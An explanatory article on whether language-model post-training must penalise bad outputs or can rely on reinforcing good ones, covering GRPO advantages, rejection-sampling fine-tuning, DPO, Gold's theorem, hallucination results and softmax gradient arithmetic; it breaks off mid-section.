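# Negative reinforcement in language-model training: must bad outputs be penalised, or is reinforcing good ones enough?

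## What does it mean to penalise a language model's output?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the output is complete. Developers first train the model to predict existing text, often 5 to 50 trillion tokens of it, according to Lambert's *Lecture 1*, part of a course on language-model training. After this stage, the model completes text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, it continues "The president of the United States in 2006 was" with George W. Bush and then with the governor of Florida. Developers therefore add a second phase, called post-training. In much of it, the model trains on its own outputs after a grader has judged them.

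Training can use the grades to make good outputs more probable, bad outputs less probable, or both. The common reinforcement-learning methods do both. If making bad outputs less probable is unnecessary, developers can just have the model imitate its own successes, which is easier. Otherwise, a model trained only on its successes will have some weakness, which developers would need to identify.

### One training step

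A language model might be trained on a simple problem such as "Alice has 3 apples, buys 2 more and gives 1 to a friend. How many does she have now?" A training step begins by sampling several complete answers, called rollouts, from the model. The rollouts differ because software draws the tokens at random, and only some reach the correct answer, 4.

A grader then gives each rollout a number, called its reward. For a sum like this, the grader can be a verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. Verifiers can also run code against tests or check that an output follows a required format. Where no program can check the answer, developers often use a reward model, a second model trained to predict which outputs people prefer.

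The step ends with an update, in which a training algorithm slightly changes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities. This makes some of the rollouts more probable and others perhaps less. The process then repeats with new prompts. From here on, "penalty" means an update that directly lowers the probability of an output the model sampled.

The probability of an output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the simpler training methods apply the same reward or penalty to every token. When they penalise a solution with nine correct steps and one wrong step, they lower the probability of all ten.

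### Learning from good outputs alone

The simplest way to teach a model to answer is imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts paired only with good answers, and training raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the same update to the model's own outputs. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the procedure as choosing prompts, sampling several completions for each, scoring them, and fine-tuning on the top scorers. Variants are called RFT, RAFT and expert iteration. In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) describe RAFT as a loop that samples rollouts, keeps only those with the highest reward, typically the ones marked correct, and trains on them before sampling again.

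Whether a completion counts as good can depend on what it is compared with. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored completions for each. Keeping the best completion for each prompt includes one with a middling score of 0.6, because the other three for that prompt scored lower. Keeping the five highest-scoring completions overall includes none from that prompt and two from another. Both rules leave the rejected completions out of the training data.

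### Where the penalty comes from

Reinforcement learning replaces this yes-or-no selection with a number that can be negative. The basic policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the parameters after each rollout by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the rollout, and π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model with parameters θ gives to y. Moving the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π makes y more probable. The step size α is a small positive number. The advantage, r − b, is the reward minus a reference reward called the baseline. The update makes y more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

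The raw reward alone does not determine whether training raises or lowers an output's probability. If three rollouts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the baseline is their average, training penalises the one that scored 0.7, even though the grader rated it fairly well.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes the update estimated from a handful of rollouts less noisy without changing the expected update, as Lambert explains. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. With a baseline of zero, wrong rollouts contribute nothing to the update, and REINFORCE amounts to imitating the model's own correct answers. With a baseline of 0.25, every wrong rollout has an advantage of −0.25, which is a penalty. Yet averaged over endless fresh rollouts, both baselines push the parameters in the same direction. Any argument that penalties matter therefore has to rest on how real training differs from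 this ideal. Real steps use few rollouts per prompt, and those rollouts often come from an earlier version of the model.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in early work on training from human feedback, gets its baseline from an additional model that predicts the expected reward at each token. PPO also limits how far each update can push an output's probability. Once the probability has moved past a set margin in the intended direction, that output stops contributing to the update.

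### GRPO, with numbers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) dispenses with the additional model, which is typically as large as the model in training, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) points out. Instead it samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt and measures each against the others:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The advantage A_i of rollout i is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO applies this advantage to every token of the rollout and keeps PPO's limit on the size of the update.

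Suppose the model answers a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two ones and six zeros.

- The mean is 2/8 = 0.25.
- The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433.
- Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73.
- Each wrong rollout has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58.

Training lowers the probability of six outputs, although no reward was negative. If the wrong answers received −1 instead of 0, the mean would become −0.5 and the standard deviation would double, leaving the advantages unchanged. The choice of formula for the standard deviation also matters little. *SPPO* (2026), a paper on training for long reasoning tasks, gives the version that corrects for small samples, which would make the advantages about +1.62 and −0.54.

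An output is penalised if the training update uses a negative advantage for it, so a developer who says "we only reward correct answers" may be penalising every wrong one.

Li, Lan and Qi (2026), in *When Right Meets Wrong*, derive the general rule for rewards of 1 and 0. If a share p of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets √((1−p)/p) and each wrong one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The total weight upward always equals the total weight downward; in the example, 2 × 1.73 matches 6 × 0.58. For groups of eight, the rule gives these values:

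| Correct rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each correct one | Advantage of each wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Mroueh (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that failures are penalised lightly when success is rare and heavily when it is common. A lone failure on a problem the model nearly always solves gets seven times the penalty of a failure on a problem it solves one time in eight.

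In the top and bottom rows, all the rollouts succeed or all fail. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing from the prompt, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes. (Some versions of GRPO also include a term that keeps the model close to its starting point, and that term still applies.) GRPO thus penalises a failure only if the same group also contains a success, so it does not penalise wrong answers to a problem that the model never solves.

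### Dropping an output and penalising it

A developer could train on the same eight rollouts in three ways. Full training uses all eight, raising the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowering that of the six wrong ones. Positive-only training raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and discards the rest. Negative-only training, which researchers have tried, lowers the probability of the six wrong rollouts and discards the two correct ones. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, call the last two methods positive and negative sample reinforcement (PSR and NSR). They show that when rewards are +1 and −1, the full training objective is the sum of the PSR and NSR objectives.

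Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is positive-only, and GRPO in its normal form is full training. Both methods generate bad outputs and use a grader to identify them. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then discards those outputs, so none of its updates are aimed at them. Their probabilities may still change, because probabilities must sum to one and an update on one output also affects others. GRPO penalises the bad outputs, using updates that aim directly to make them less likely.

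The distinction also complicates experiments. Zhu and colleagues trained their one-sided variants on only the correct or only the incorrect rollouts, so each variant had fewer samples per batch than full training did. In the example above, positive-only training learns from two rollouts and full training from eight. Part of any difference in their results could come from the amount of data rather than from whether rollouts were reinforced or penalised.

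The term "negative reinforcement" can also cause confusion because it has a different meaning in psychology, where it means making a behaviour more frequent by taking away something unpleasant. For example, a car stops chiming when the driver buckles the seat belt, so the driver buckles up more often. Psychologists call it punishment when a consequence makes a behaviour less frequent. Machine-learning papers, including Zhu and colleagues', use "negative reinforcement" for something close to punishment, so "penalty" is a clearer term.

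### Penalties in preference training

Some training data come as pairs, with a better and a worse output for the same prompt. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) learns from such pairs without a separate reward model. It adjusts the parameters to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

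The chosen output is y_c and the rejected one is y_r. The model π_ref is a frozen copy from before training, so each fraction measures how much an output's probability has changed since then. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the frozen copy. The loss falls as the chosen output's fraction rises relative to the rejected output's.

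DPO includes a penalty, because part of its update lowers the probability of the rejected output. But its loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, so it also shrinks when both become less probable and the rejected one falls further. Lambert describes this known weakness.

Preference training can penalise an output that isn't bad, only less preferred than the one it is paired with. In his lecture, Lambert shows two one-sentence explanations of why the sky is blue. The chosen one names Rayleigh scattering. The rejected one is vague and mentions "the atmosphere and stuff", but it isn't false.

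### Whose outputs, and how old?

Data are on-policy if the current model sampled them, and off-policy if they came from an older version of the model, another model or people. The derivation of REINFORCE assumes strictly on-policy data, but Lambert reports that developers commonly take one to four update steps on a batch of rollouts before sampling again. By the second step, the rollouts come from a slightly older model. Large training systems also generate rollouts and compute updates on separate machines, which adds delay. PPO and GRPO correct for the mismatch by comparing an output's current probability with its probability when it was sampled. DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it is off-policy from the start.

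An on-policy penalty applies to a mistake the model has just made, while an off-policy penalty may apply to one it had already stopped making or never made.

### Two measurements

Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Researchers usually estimate it by sampling more than k answers and calculating how often k of them chosen at random would include a correct one. For the problem with two correct answers in eight, pass@1 is 25% and pass@4 is about 79%.

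Pass@k can distinguish models that score the same on a single try. If one model always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the other half, and a second model solves every problem half the time, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With eight tries per problem, the first still scores 50%, while the second scores above 99%.

Entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities are. If two tokens are equally likely to come next, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.08 bits. Low entropy means that repeated samples will be similar, which is fine when they are right. Researchers track entropy during training because a fall can warn them that the model's outputs are becoming less varied, which makes another attempt less likely to succeed after several have failed.

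### Four meanings of "robust"

Whether a model needs penalties to be robust depends on what it has to withstand. "Robust" can mean four things, and a method may do well on one and badly on another.

- **Unfamiliar problems.** Does the model keep its ability when the problems differ from those in training, or has it learned only what worked on those?
- **Repeated samples.** If a user draws a hundred answers to a hard problem, is a correct one still likely to be among them? High pass@k at large k is robustness in this sense.
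- **Hostile prompts.** When someone words a request so as to draw out a harmful answer, does the model still avoid giving one? Average performance says little here, since an attacker needs only one wording that works.
- **Grading errors.** Verifiers reject right answers that arrive in an odd format, and reward models can favour length over accuracy. How much damage do such mistakes do when a wrong grade can push a good output down as well as lift a bad one up?

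## Why might good examples alone not be enough?

The theoretical case for showing a learner bad examples dates back to at least 1967, when the computer scientist E. Mark Gold studied whether a learner could work out a language from its sentences alone. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, so the results also apply to the set of true statements or the set of acceptable answers.

### Gold's theorem

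Gold's learner has a list of candidate languages, one of which is the target. It receives strings from the target one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every string in the target eventually appears. After each string, the learner names a candidate. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the target. A collection of languages is learnable if a single learner succeeds on every language in it, whatever the order of the strings.

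Many collections of languages are not learnable in this sense. According to *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004), a collection is unlearnable if it contains both an endless chain of languages, each including everything in the one before and something more, and the language that combines them all.

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates the theorem with sets of whole numbers. In a simplified version of its example, the first language contains every whole number from −1 upward, the second every whole number from −2 upward, and so on. One more language contains all the whole numbers. Suppose the lowest number the learner has seen so far is −5. If it guesses "from −5 upward" and the target language goes lower, a lower number will eventually appear and expose the mistake. If it guesses "all whole numbers" and the target language stops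 at −5, every later example will fit the guess, so no further good example can reveal that the learner has overgeneralised.

Always guessing the smallest language that fits the examples fails too. When the target is all the whole numbers, including the negative ones, lower numbers keep appearing and the learner never stops revising its answer. The proof of the theorem extends this problem to any learner. The learner sees numbers from −1 upward until it settles on the first language, then −2 is added until it settles on the second, and so on. If it switches every time, it sees a complete listing of the whole numbers without ever settling on them, but if it stops switching at some stage, it is stuck on a wrong answer.

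Learners that also see labelled non-members can avoid this trap. Suppose the learner receives every possible string, each labelled "yes" or "no" for whether it is in the target language. It can guess "all whole numbers" until a number is labelled "no", and from then on guess that the language starts just above the highest such number. If the target starts at −5, the learner's guess is correct once it sees −6 labelled "no". The same approach works for any countable collection, meaning one whose languages can be put in a numbered list. The learner guesses the first language on the list that agrees with all the labels so far. Every wrong language listed before the target disagrees with the target about some string, and the label on that string eventually rules that language out.

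According to Gold's abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, a learner given the labels can learn the context-sensitive languages, a large class of formal languages. Without the labels, it cannot learn even the regular languages, which a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise.

Some collections of languages can be learned from good examples alone. Dana Angluin found the exact condition in 1980, and *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates it. Each language must have a finite set of members that are not all contained in a smaller candidate language within it. "All whole numbers" has no such set, because any finite set of numbers also fits a language that contains only the whole numbers from some low enough starting point upward.

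Johnson wrote to correct linguists and psychologists who had used the theorem to draw exaggerated conclusions about how children learn to talk. The theorem covers learners with any bias, including those that treat the absence of a sentence as evidence against it. But a learner counts as successful only if it reaches exactly the right answer, however long that takes, for every possible ordering of the examples, however unhelpful. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which is not a problem for actual calculators.

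Learning can fail even when examples are drawn at random rather than in a perverse order. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) cites a 1988 result of Angluin's for this case. If a collection of languages is unlearnable in Gold's sense, then for any learner there is a target and a source of random examples on which, with probability at least one third, the learner never settles on the right answer.

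### Valid outputs and varied outputs

A language model has an easier job than Gold's learner because it only has to produce good outputs, not identify the set they come from. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that, for every countable collection of infinite languages, one algorithm eventually outputs only new strings from the target language, even though it sees only good examples and gets no feedback on its own outputs. In the whole-number example, the algorithm can simply output a number higher than any it has seen, because that number is in every candidate language.

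The method is also very limited, since it never outputs a number below the smallest example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm can narrow similarly, because it keeps a provisional guess at the language and shrinks it as examples arrive. Early on, it may output strings outside the target language, which they compare to hallucination, the confident production of falsehoods. Later, it may draw on a shrinking part of the target language, which they compare to mode collapse, a loss of variety.

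Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a generator could avoid both faults. They call a generator consistent if it eventually produces only unseen strings from the target, and say it has breadth if it can eventually produce all of them. The generator learns from random draws from a distribution that covers the whole target and nothing else. They proved that no generator working token by token can achieve both consistency and breadth for any collection that is unlearnable in Gold's sense. This holds even if the generator is allowed to miss a finite number of strings, provided its range of possible outputs eventually stops changing. If the generator also receives strings labelled as outside the target, it can achieve both for every countable collection. They take this as evidence that feedback after pretraining can be crucial for reducing hallucinations without losing variety.

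The theorem's definitions are strict, which limits how much it implies about real models. Any output with a nonzero probability counts as possible. A language model normally gives every token at least a tiny probability, so by this standard it hallucinates whatever it actually outputs, whereas users care how often it hallucinates in practice.

Results on partial breadth are more mixed. Kalavasis and colleagues report that Kleinberg and Wei later designed an algorithm that uses only good examples, eventually stops hallucinating, and still covers a substantial fraction of the target. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) proves that for some collections, tolerating more hallucination does not increase breadth. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) studies generators that must also produce preferred strings promptly. In that setting, breadth requires some hallucination,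 though a good algorithm can make it rare.

### Information about errors

Another program might catch a generator's errors. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, studied a detector that sees true statements one after another and can check whether the model can produce any given statement. The detector must eventually settle on the correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false statement. They proved that this is possible from true statements alone exactly when the collection is learnable in Gold's sense. In the whole-number example, suppose a model outputs −50 and the detector has seen nothing below −5. The detector can't tell whether the model is wrong or the examples just haven't included −50 yet.

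A detector given statements labelled true or false can always detect hallucination. It reports hallucination if it finds a statement labelled false that the model can produce. This works because the stream eventually labels every false statement, which no real grader will do. Karbasi and colleagues also assume perfect labels, unlimited computation and no prompts. They argue that these generous assumptions make the impossibility result more convincing, since detection is harder in practice, but the same reasoning makes the possibility result less reassuring.

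*Language Generation in the Limit* (2025), a later paper with the same main title as Kleinberg and Mullainathan's, studies generators that can query whether a particular string is in the target. These queries extend the range of collections from which valid generation is possible only when there are infinitely many of them. Developers can label only finitely many outputs, so theorems about infinite streams are a poor guide to how useful those labels are.

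More importantly, these theorems give a reason to find out which outputs are bad, but they don't establish that training has to penalise them. The learner that Kalavasis and colleagues describe uses labelled non-members to identify the target language, then generates from it. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning also uses information about bad outputs without penalising them.

Li, Jiang and colleagues show that the form of the information can affect whether a learner identifies the target language. Their learner receives pairs containing one good and one bad string, without being told which is which. Suppose there are two candidate languages with no strings in common. A single good example identifies the target, but an endless series of pairs with one string from each language never does. Now suppose every string is good except one. If the supposedly good examples can include a single mistake,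 they may list every string, and the learner cannot find the exception. Every correct pair contains the exception, so a learner given pairs can find it even if any finite number of them are wrong. Preference data normally also show which output is better, so they carry more information than these pairs.

### Why pretraining produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a result that is closer to real training, because it concerns how often a model errs. Pretraining fits the model to the probabilities of existing text. They proved that this leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their bound is

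$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal V|}{|\mathcal E|}-\delta$$

Here err is the probability that the model generates a plausible falsehood, and |𝓥| and |𝓔| are the numbers of valid strings and plausible falsehoods. The term err_iiv (for "Is-It-Valid") is the model's error rate when used to classify an equal mixture of valid text and random falsehoods, where a string counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|𝓔|. Miscalibration, δ, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to strings above that threshold and how often they really occur.

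Each person, for example, has one true birthday and 364 false ones, so |𝓥|/|𝓔| is tiny. If the model has never seen a person's birthday, no pattern can help it tell the true date from the others. Its classification error is then near 50%, and the bound puts its generation error near 100%. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, requesting an answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

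The theorem assumes error-free text, a finite set of plausible strings and a model that is close to calibrated. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces good calibration. Later training may not preserve it, so the bound does not make hallucination inevitable in a finished model. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never states a false birthday. The practical problem is teaching a model to give that answer only when it doesn't know.

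### Teaching a model to guess

Training a language model to imitate correct answers can teach it to make things up. Yoav Goldberg, a researcher in natural language processing, made this argument in a 2023 note on reinforcement learning for language models, drawing on John Schulman, then at OpenAI. Suppose developers fine-tune a model on a question about someone's birthday, paired with the correct date. This teaches the model to use what it has learned if it picked up the date in pretraining, but to state a date confidently without any basis if it didn't. The developers can't easily tell which they are teaching. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so it can penalise a made-up date.

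Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study that fits this account. In it, Gekhman and others found that fine-tuning on new information could at first reduce hallucinations and then increase them.

The argument applies most strongly to imitating answers that people wrote. Training a model on its own correct answers is safer, because most of them come from questions it can really answer, but some are lucky guesses. If a model guesses people's birthdays at random and developers sample eight answers per person, at least one answer will be correct for about 2% of people. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning then trains the model on those correct guesses and discards the wrong ones.

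Penalising the misses is not a cure by itself. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess can then only gain. Training with the same scoring has the same effect. Take the earlier GRPO group of eight rollouts with two correct answers, and suppose that the other six are four wrong answers and two abstentions. The advantages depend on whether a wrong answer scores 0 or −1:

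| Rollouts | Advantage if wrong answers score 0 | Advantage if wrong answers score −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 correct (score 1) | +1.73 | +1.51 |
| 2 "I don't know" (score 0) | −0.58 | +0.30 |
| 4 wrong | −0.58 | −0.90 |

With the usual scoring, GRPO penalises an honest abstention as much as a fabrication. Scoring wrong answers below abstentions makes the abstentions more likely after training. This change matters even more when the model never finds the answer, because the usual scoring then gives every response the same reward and provides no training signal. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, for example, scoring wrong answers at −1 gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58.

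The deduction for a wrong answer determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −c, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds c/(1+c). This threshold is 50% for a deduction of one point and 75% for three.

Even this does not strictly require a penalty. Adding one point to every score gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. With a baseline of zero, REINFORCE would then train the model to imitate correct answers at double weight and abstentions at single weight, while wrong answers would contribute nothing to the update. Like any change of baseline, this leaves the expected update the same, so in principle the grader only has to rank abstaining above being wrong.

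### An experiment with wrong answers

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured what wrong answers add to training. They fine-tuned one copy of Mistral-7B, a pretrained language model, on correct answers to questions from ARC, a set of multiple-choice school science questions, and a second copy on wrong answers. For the question "What can a flower become?", they trained the first copy on "a fruit" and the second on wrong answers such as "a leaf". To choose among the options in a test question, they scored each option by subtracting the second copy's log-probability from the first copy's. They called this likelihood-ratio model Likra.

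The base model answered 60% of the test questions correctly. Fine-tuning on all 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66%, and Likra reached 81%. Most of Likra's gain came suddenly, with nearly 15 percentage points added between 64 and 128 wrong answers, a difference of only eight training updates. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point on average. Likra did about as well when Hamdan and Yuret replaced the copy trained on correct answers with the base model.

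Plausible wrong answers, or near-misses, helped Likra most. But wrong answers from a completely different test, such as "is playing the piano" in reply to a chemistry question, still brought it to about 70%. Those answers can't have taught it much about mistakes in science, so part of the gain probably comes from cancelling the base model's general preference for some phrasings over others.

Likra also did well on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage. It scored 96%, against 85% for fine-tuning on correct endings. That result is harder to interpret because a program wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings and people wrote the right ones, so the second copy may have learned to recognise machine-written text.

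The second copy learned to imitate wrong answers, and the subtraction took place only at scoring, so no update in this experiment was a penalty. Hamdan and Yuret acknowledge that Likra cannot easily write text, so they could test it only on multiple-choice questions. Still, the results show that a small number of wrong answers can contain information that thousands of correct ones don't, at least for telling right answers from wrong ones.

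### What a pretrained model already has

The best reply to the case for negative examples is that a pretrained model has already learned from trillions of tokens, which include corrections, refutations and arguments about what is true. Gold's learner has only the examples as a reason to favour one candidate language over another. Hamdan and Yuret think a few hundred wrong answers could not have taught their model the missing science, so it must have had the knowledge already. On this view, later training mostly selects among behaviours the model can already produce, which is much easier than picking one language out of infinitely many.

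Kleinberg and Mullainathan note that good examples are always enough in the long run when there are only finitely many candidate languages. They give the example of two languages, one containing all strings and the other only strings of even length. A learner can guess the even-length language until an odd-length string arrives. No fixed number of even-length strings proves that guess right, but a single odd-length string labelled as valid or invalid would show which language is correct.

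But a learner that reasons about probabilities doesn't need proof. Suppose the examples are random and half the strings in the unrestricted language are odd. The chance of drawing 20 strings from that language and seeing only even ones is about one in a million, so the learner can be almost certain that odd strings are excluded, although nobody labelled one as wrong. Similarly, a model that imitates thousands of polite answers becomes less likely to swear, partly because raising the probability of some outputs must lower the probability of others.

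This kind of inference works much less well for rare errors. If only one string in a thousand were odd, 20 random examples from the unrestricted language would contain no odd strings 98% of the time, so their absence would be very weak evidence of a restriction. This matters for hostile prompts, because people often write them to draw out something a model would otherwise rarely produce.

Training only on good examples also works less well for errors that resemble good answers. Hamdan and Yuret found that, in the copy trained only on correct answers, text from an unrelated test and wrong answers from other science questions became less likely during fine-tuning. The most plausible wrong answer to the question itself hardly became less likely.

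## How does a penalty change the model's probabilities?

Before each token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit or score. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If z_v is the score of token v, its probability is

$$\pi_v=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the probabilities, so only the differences between scores matter. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the scores, but the effect of a reward or a penalty is easier to see if we pretend that training can move each score directly.

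### One reward and one penalty

REINFORCE follows the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. For a sampled token y, that gradient is 1 − π_y with respect to its own score and −π_v with respect to the score of any other token v. With an advantage of +1 or −1, the scores therefore change in proportion to these amounts:

| | Sampled token y | Every other token v |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | +(1 − π_y) | −π_v |
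| Penalty | −(1 − π_y) | +π_v |

A penalty lowers the sampled token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's current probability. A reward moves the scores in the opposite direction.

Zhu and colleagues differentiate the probability instead of its logarithm, so every entry in their version is also multiplied by π_y. The loss they trained with divides by the token's probability at the time of sampling, which cancels this factor at the first update. The difference is large for rare tokens. For a penalised token with a probability of 1%, their formula lowers the score by about 0.01, but the loss they used lowers it by about 0.99.

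Suppose a question has two correct one-token answers, "1/2" and "0.5", which the model gives with probabilities of 15% and 5%. The other 80% of the time, it gives the wrong answer "2". The table shows how one reward and one penalty change these probabilities. It uses a step size of 1, far larger than in real training, to make the changes visible.

| | "1/2" (correct) | "0.5" (correct) | "2" (wrong) |
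|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| Score change from rewarding "1/2" | +0.85 | −0.05 | −0.80 |
| Probability after that reward | 46.3% | 6.3% | 47.4% |
| Score change from penalising "2" | +0.15 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| Probability after that penalty | 19.8% | 6.0% | 74.3% |

Rewarding "1/2" lowers the score of "0.5", although "0.5" is also correct, while penalising "2" raises the scores of both correct answers. Zhu and colleagues use this contrast to explain why training on successes reduces variety. In this example, however, the reward also makes "0.5" more probable, despite lowering its score, because the score of "2" falls much further. Compared with "1/2", "0.5" still becomes less likely, going from a third as likely to about a seventh as likely.

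Later in training, both updates can lower the probability of the less common correct answer. Suppose the probabilities have reached 70% for "1/2", 20% for "0.5" and 10% for "2". Rewarding "1/2" then cuts "0.5" from 20% to 13.7%. Penalising "2" instead cuts "0.5" to 14.4%, even though the penalty raises the score of "0.5", because it raises the score of "1/2" by more.

### Why the two signals agree on average

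The probabilities of all the good and bad outputs add up to 1, so making good outputs more probable in total is the same thing as making bad ones less probable in total. Let p be the probability that the model's output is correct. Since π∇log π = ∇π, the average update over fresh rollouts is

$$\text{positive-only:}\quad \sum_{\text{good }y}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=\nabla p$$

$$\text{negative-only:}\quad -\sum_{\text{bad }y}\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)=-\nabla(1-p)=\nabla p$$

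In the example, positive-only training updates on "1/2" 15% of the time and on "0.5" 5% of the time. Negative-only training updates on "2" 80% of the time. The average score changes are

$$0.15\,(0.85,-0.05,-0.80)+0.05\,(-0.15,0.95,-0.80)=(0.12,\,0.04,\,-0.16)$$

$$0.80\,(0.15,\,0.05,\,-0.20)=(0.12,\,0.04,\,-0.16)$$

The large, rare rewards and small, frequent penalties here produce the same average update. That update raises "1/2" three times as much as "0.5". Both signals therefore cause some narrowing towards the most common correct answer, even with unlimited samples.

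The two objectives that Zhu and colleagues separate also have the same gradient everywhere. For each prompt, the positive loss is −p and the negative loss is 1 − p, so they differ only by a constant.

For a token in the middle of a long solution, let p be the chance of success just before the model chooses it, and q_v the chance of success once it has chosen v. Under either signal, the average change in the score of v is

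$$\pi_v\,(q_v-p)$$

So positive-only training lowers, on average, the probability of a token that leads to failure more often than its alternatives do, because it reinforces the alternatives more often.

Davis and Recht (2025) prove a more general result in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* Suppose training gives correct rollouts one weight and wrong rollouts another, and both weights may depend on how many of the other rollouts for the prompt succeeded. Then only the difference between the two weights affects the expected update, which always points along the gradient of p. The proof applies to neural network parameters as well as to freely adjustable scores.

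### Few rollouts and early commitment

The proofs average over infinitely many rollouts, but a training step may have only eight per prompt. In the example, about 17% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and about 66% do not contain "0.5". If a group contains "1/2" but not "0.5", positive-only training lowers the score of "0.5". *F-GRPO* (2026) proves that groups with fewer correct rollouts cover, on average, less of the correct answers' total probability. By contrast, penalising "2" always raises the score of each correct answer by a fixed amount.

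Whether penalties are less noisy depends on how the model's errors are spread across wrong answers. With a single rollout, the variance of the positive-only update in the example is about 23 times that of the negative-only update, because the model has only one wrong answer to give. If the 80% were split among 80 wrong answers, with 1% each, the negative-only update would be noisier by a factor of nearly six, because each penalty would land on a different wrong answer.

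Noise matters because the model generates its own training data. If the model happens to sample an answer early and gets rewarded, it samples that answer more often and collects more rewards for it. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied this in a problem with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, using natural policy gradient, a variant that takes larger steps when it samples a rare option. They compared two baselines that give equally noisy updates, one half a point above the baseline that minimises noise and the other half a point below it. With the lower baseline, runs quickly committed to one option, and some settled on the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, which produces more penalties, all 15 runs reached the best option.

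In a simpler test, with options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of 100 runs got stuck on the worthless option, and the share rose with step size. Mei and colleagues (2023), in *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization*, later proved that natural policy gradient avoids this kind of failure when it uses the expected reward as the baseline and a suitable step size. They attribute the benefit to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance, because the variance can still be unbounded.

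These results support only a narrow worry about language models. A baseline of −1 reinforces every option the learner tries, including the worthless one. Positive-only training with rewards of 1 and 0 has a baseline of zero and never reinforces a wrong answer, so it shouldn't get stuck on one. It can still commit to whichever correct answer it finds first or, where rewards are graded, to a mediocre one. The proofs of failure also concern natural policy gradient. For ordinary policy gradient, which is closer to what language-model training uses, Chung and colleagues prove convergence in the two-option case, although they saw similar early commitment in their experiments.

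### Which problems count most

Training methods also scale their updates differently. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning often averages over the correct rollouts only, which divides the expected update by p. Davis and Recht show that this amounts to maximising roughly log p. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and roughly maximises the arcsine of √p. By the same reasoning, averaging over the wrong rollouts only divides the expected update by 1 − p. With many rollouts per prompt, these choices multiply the gradient of p by the following factors:

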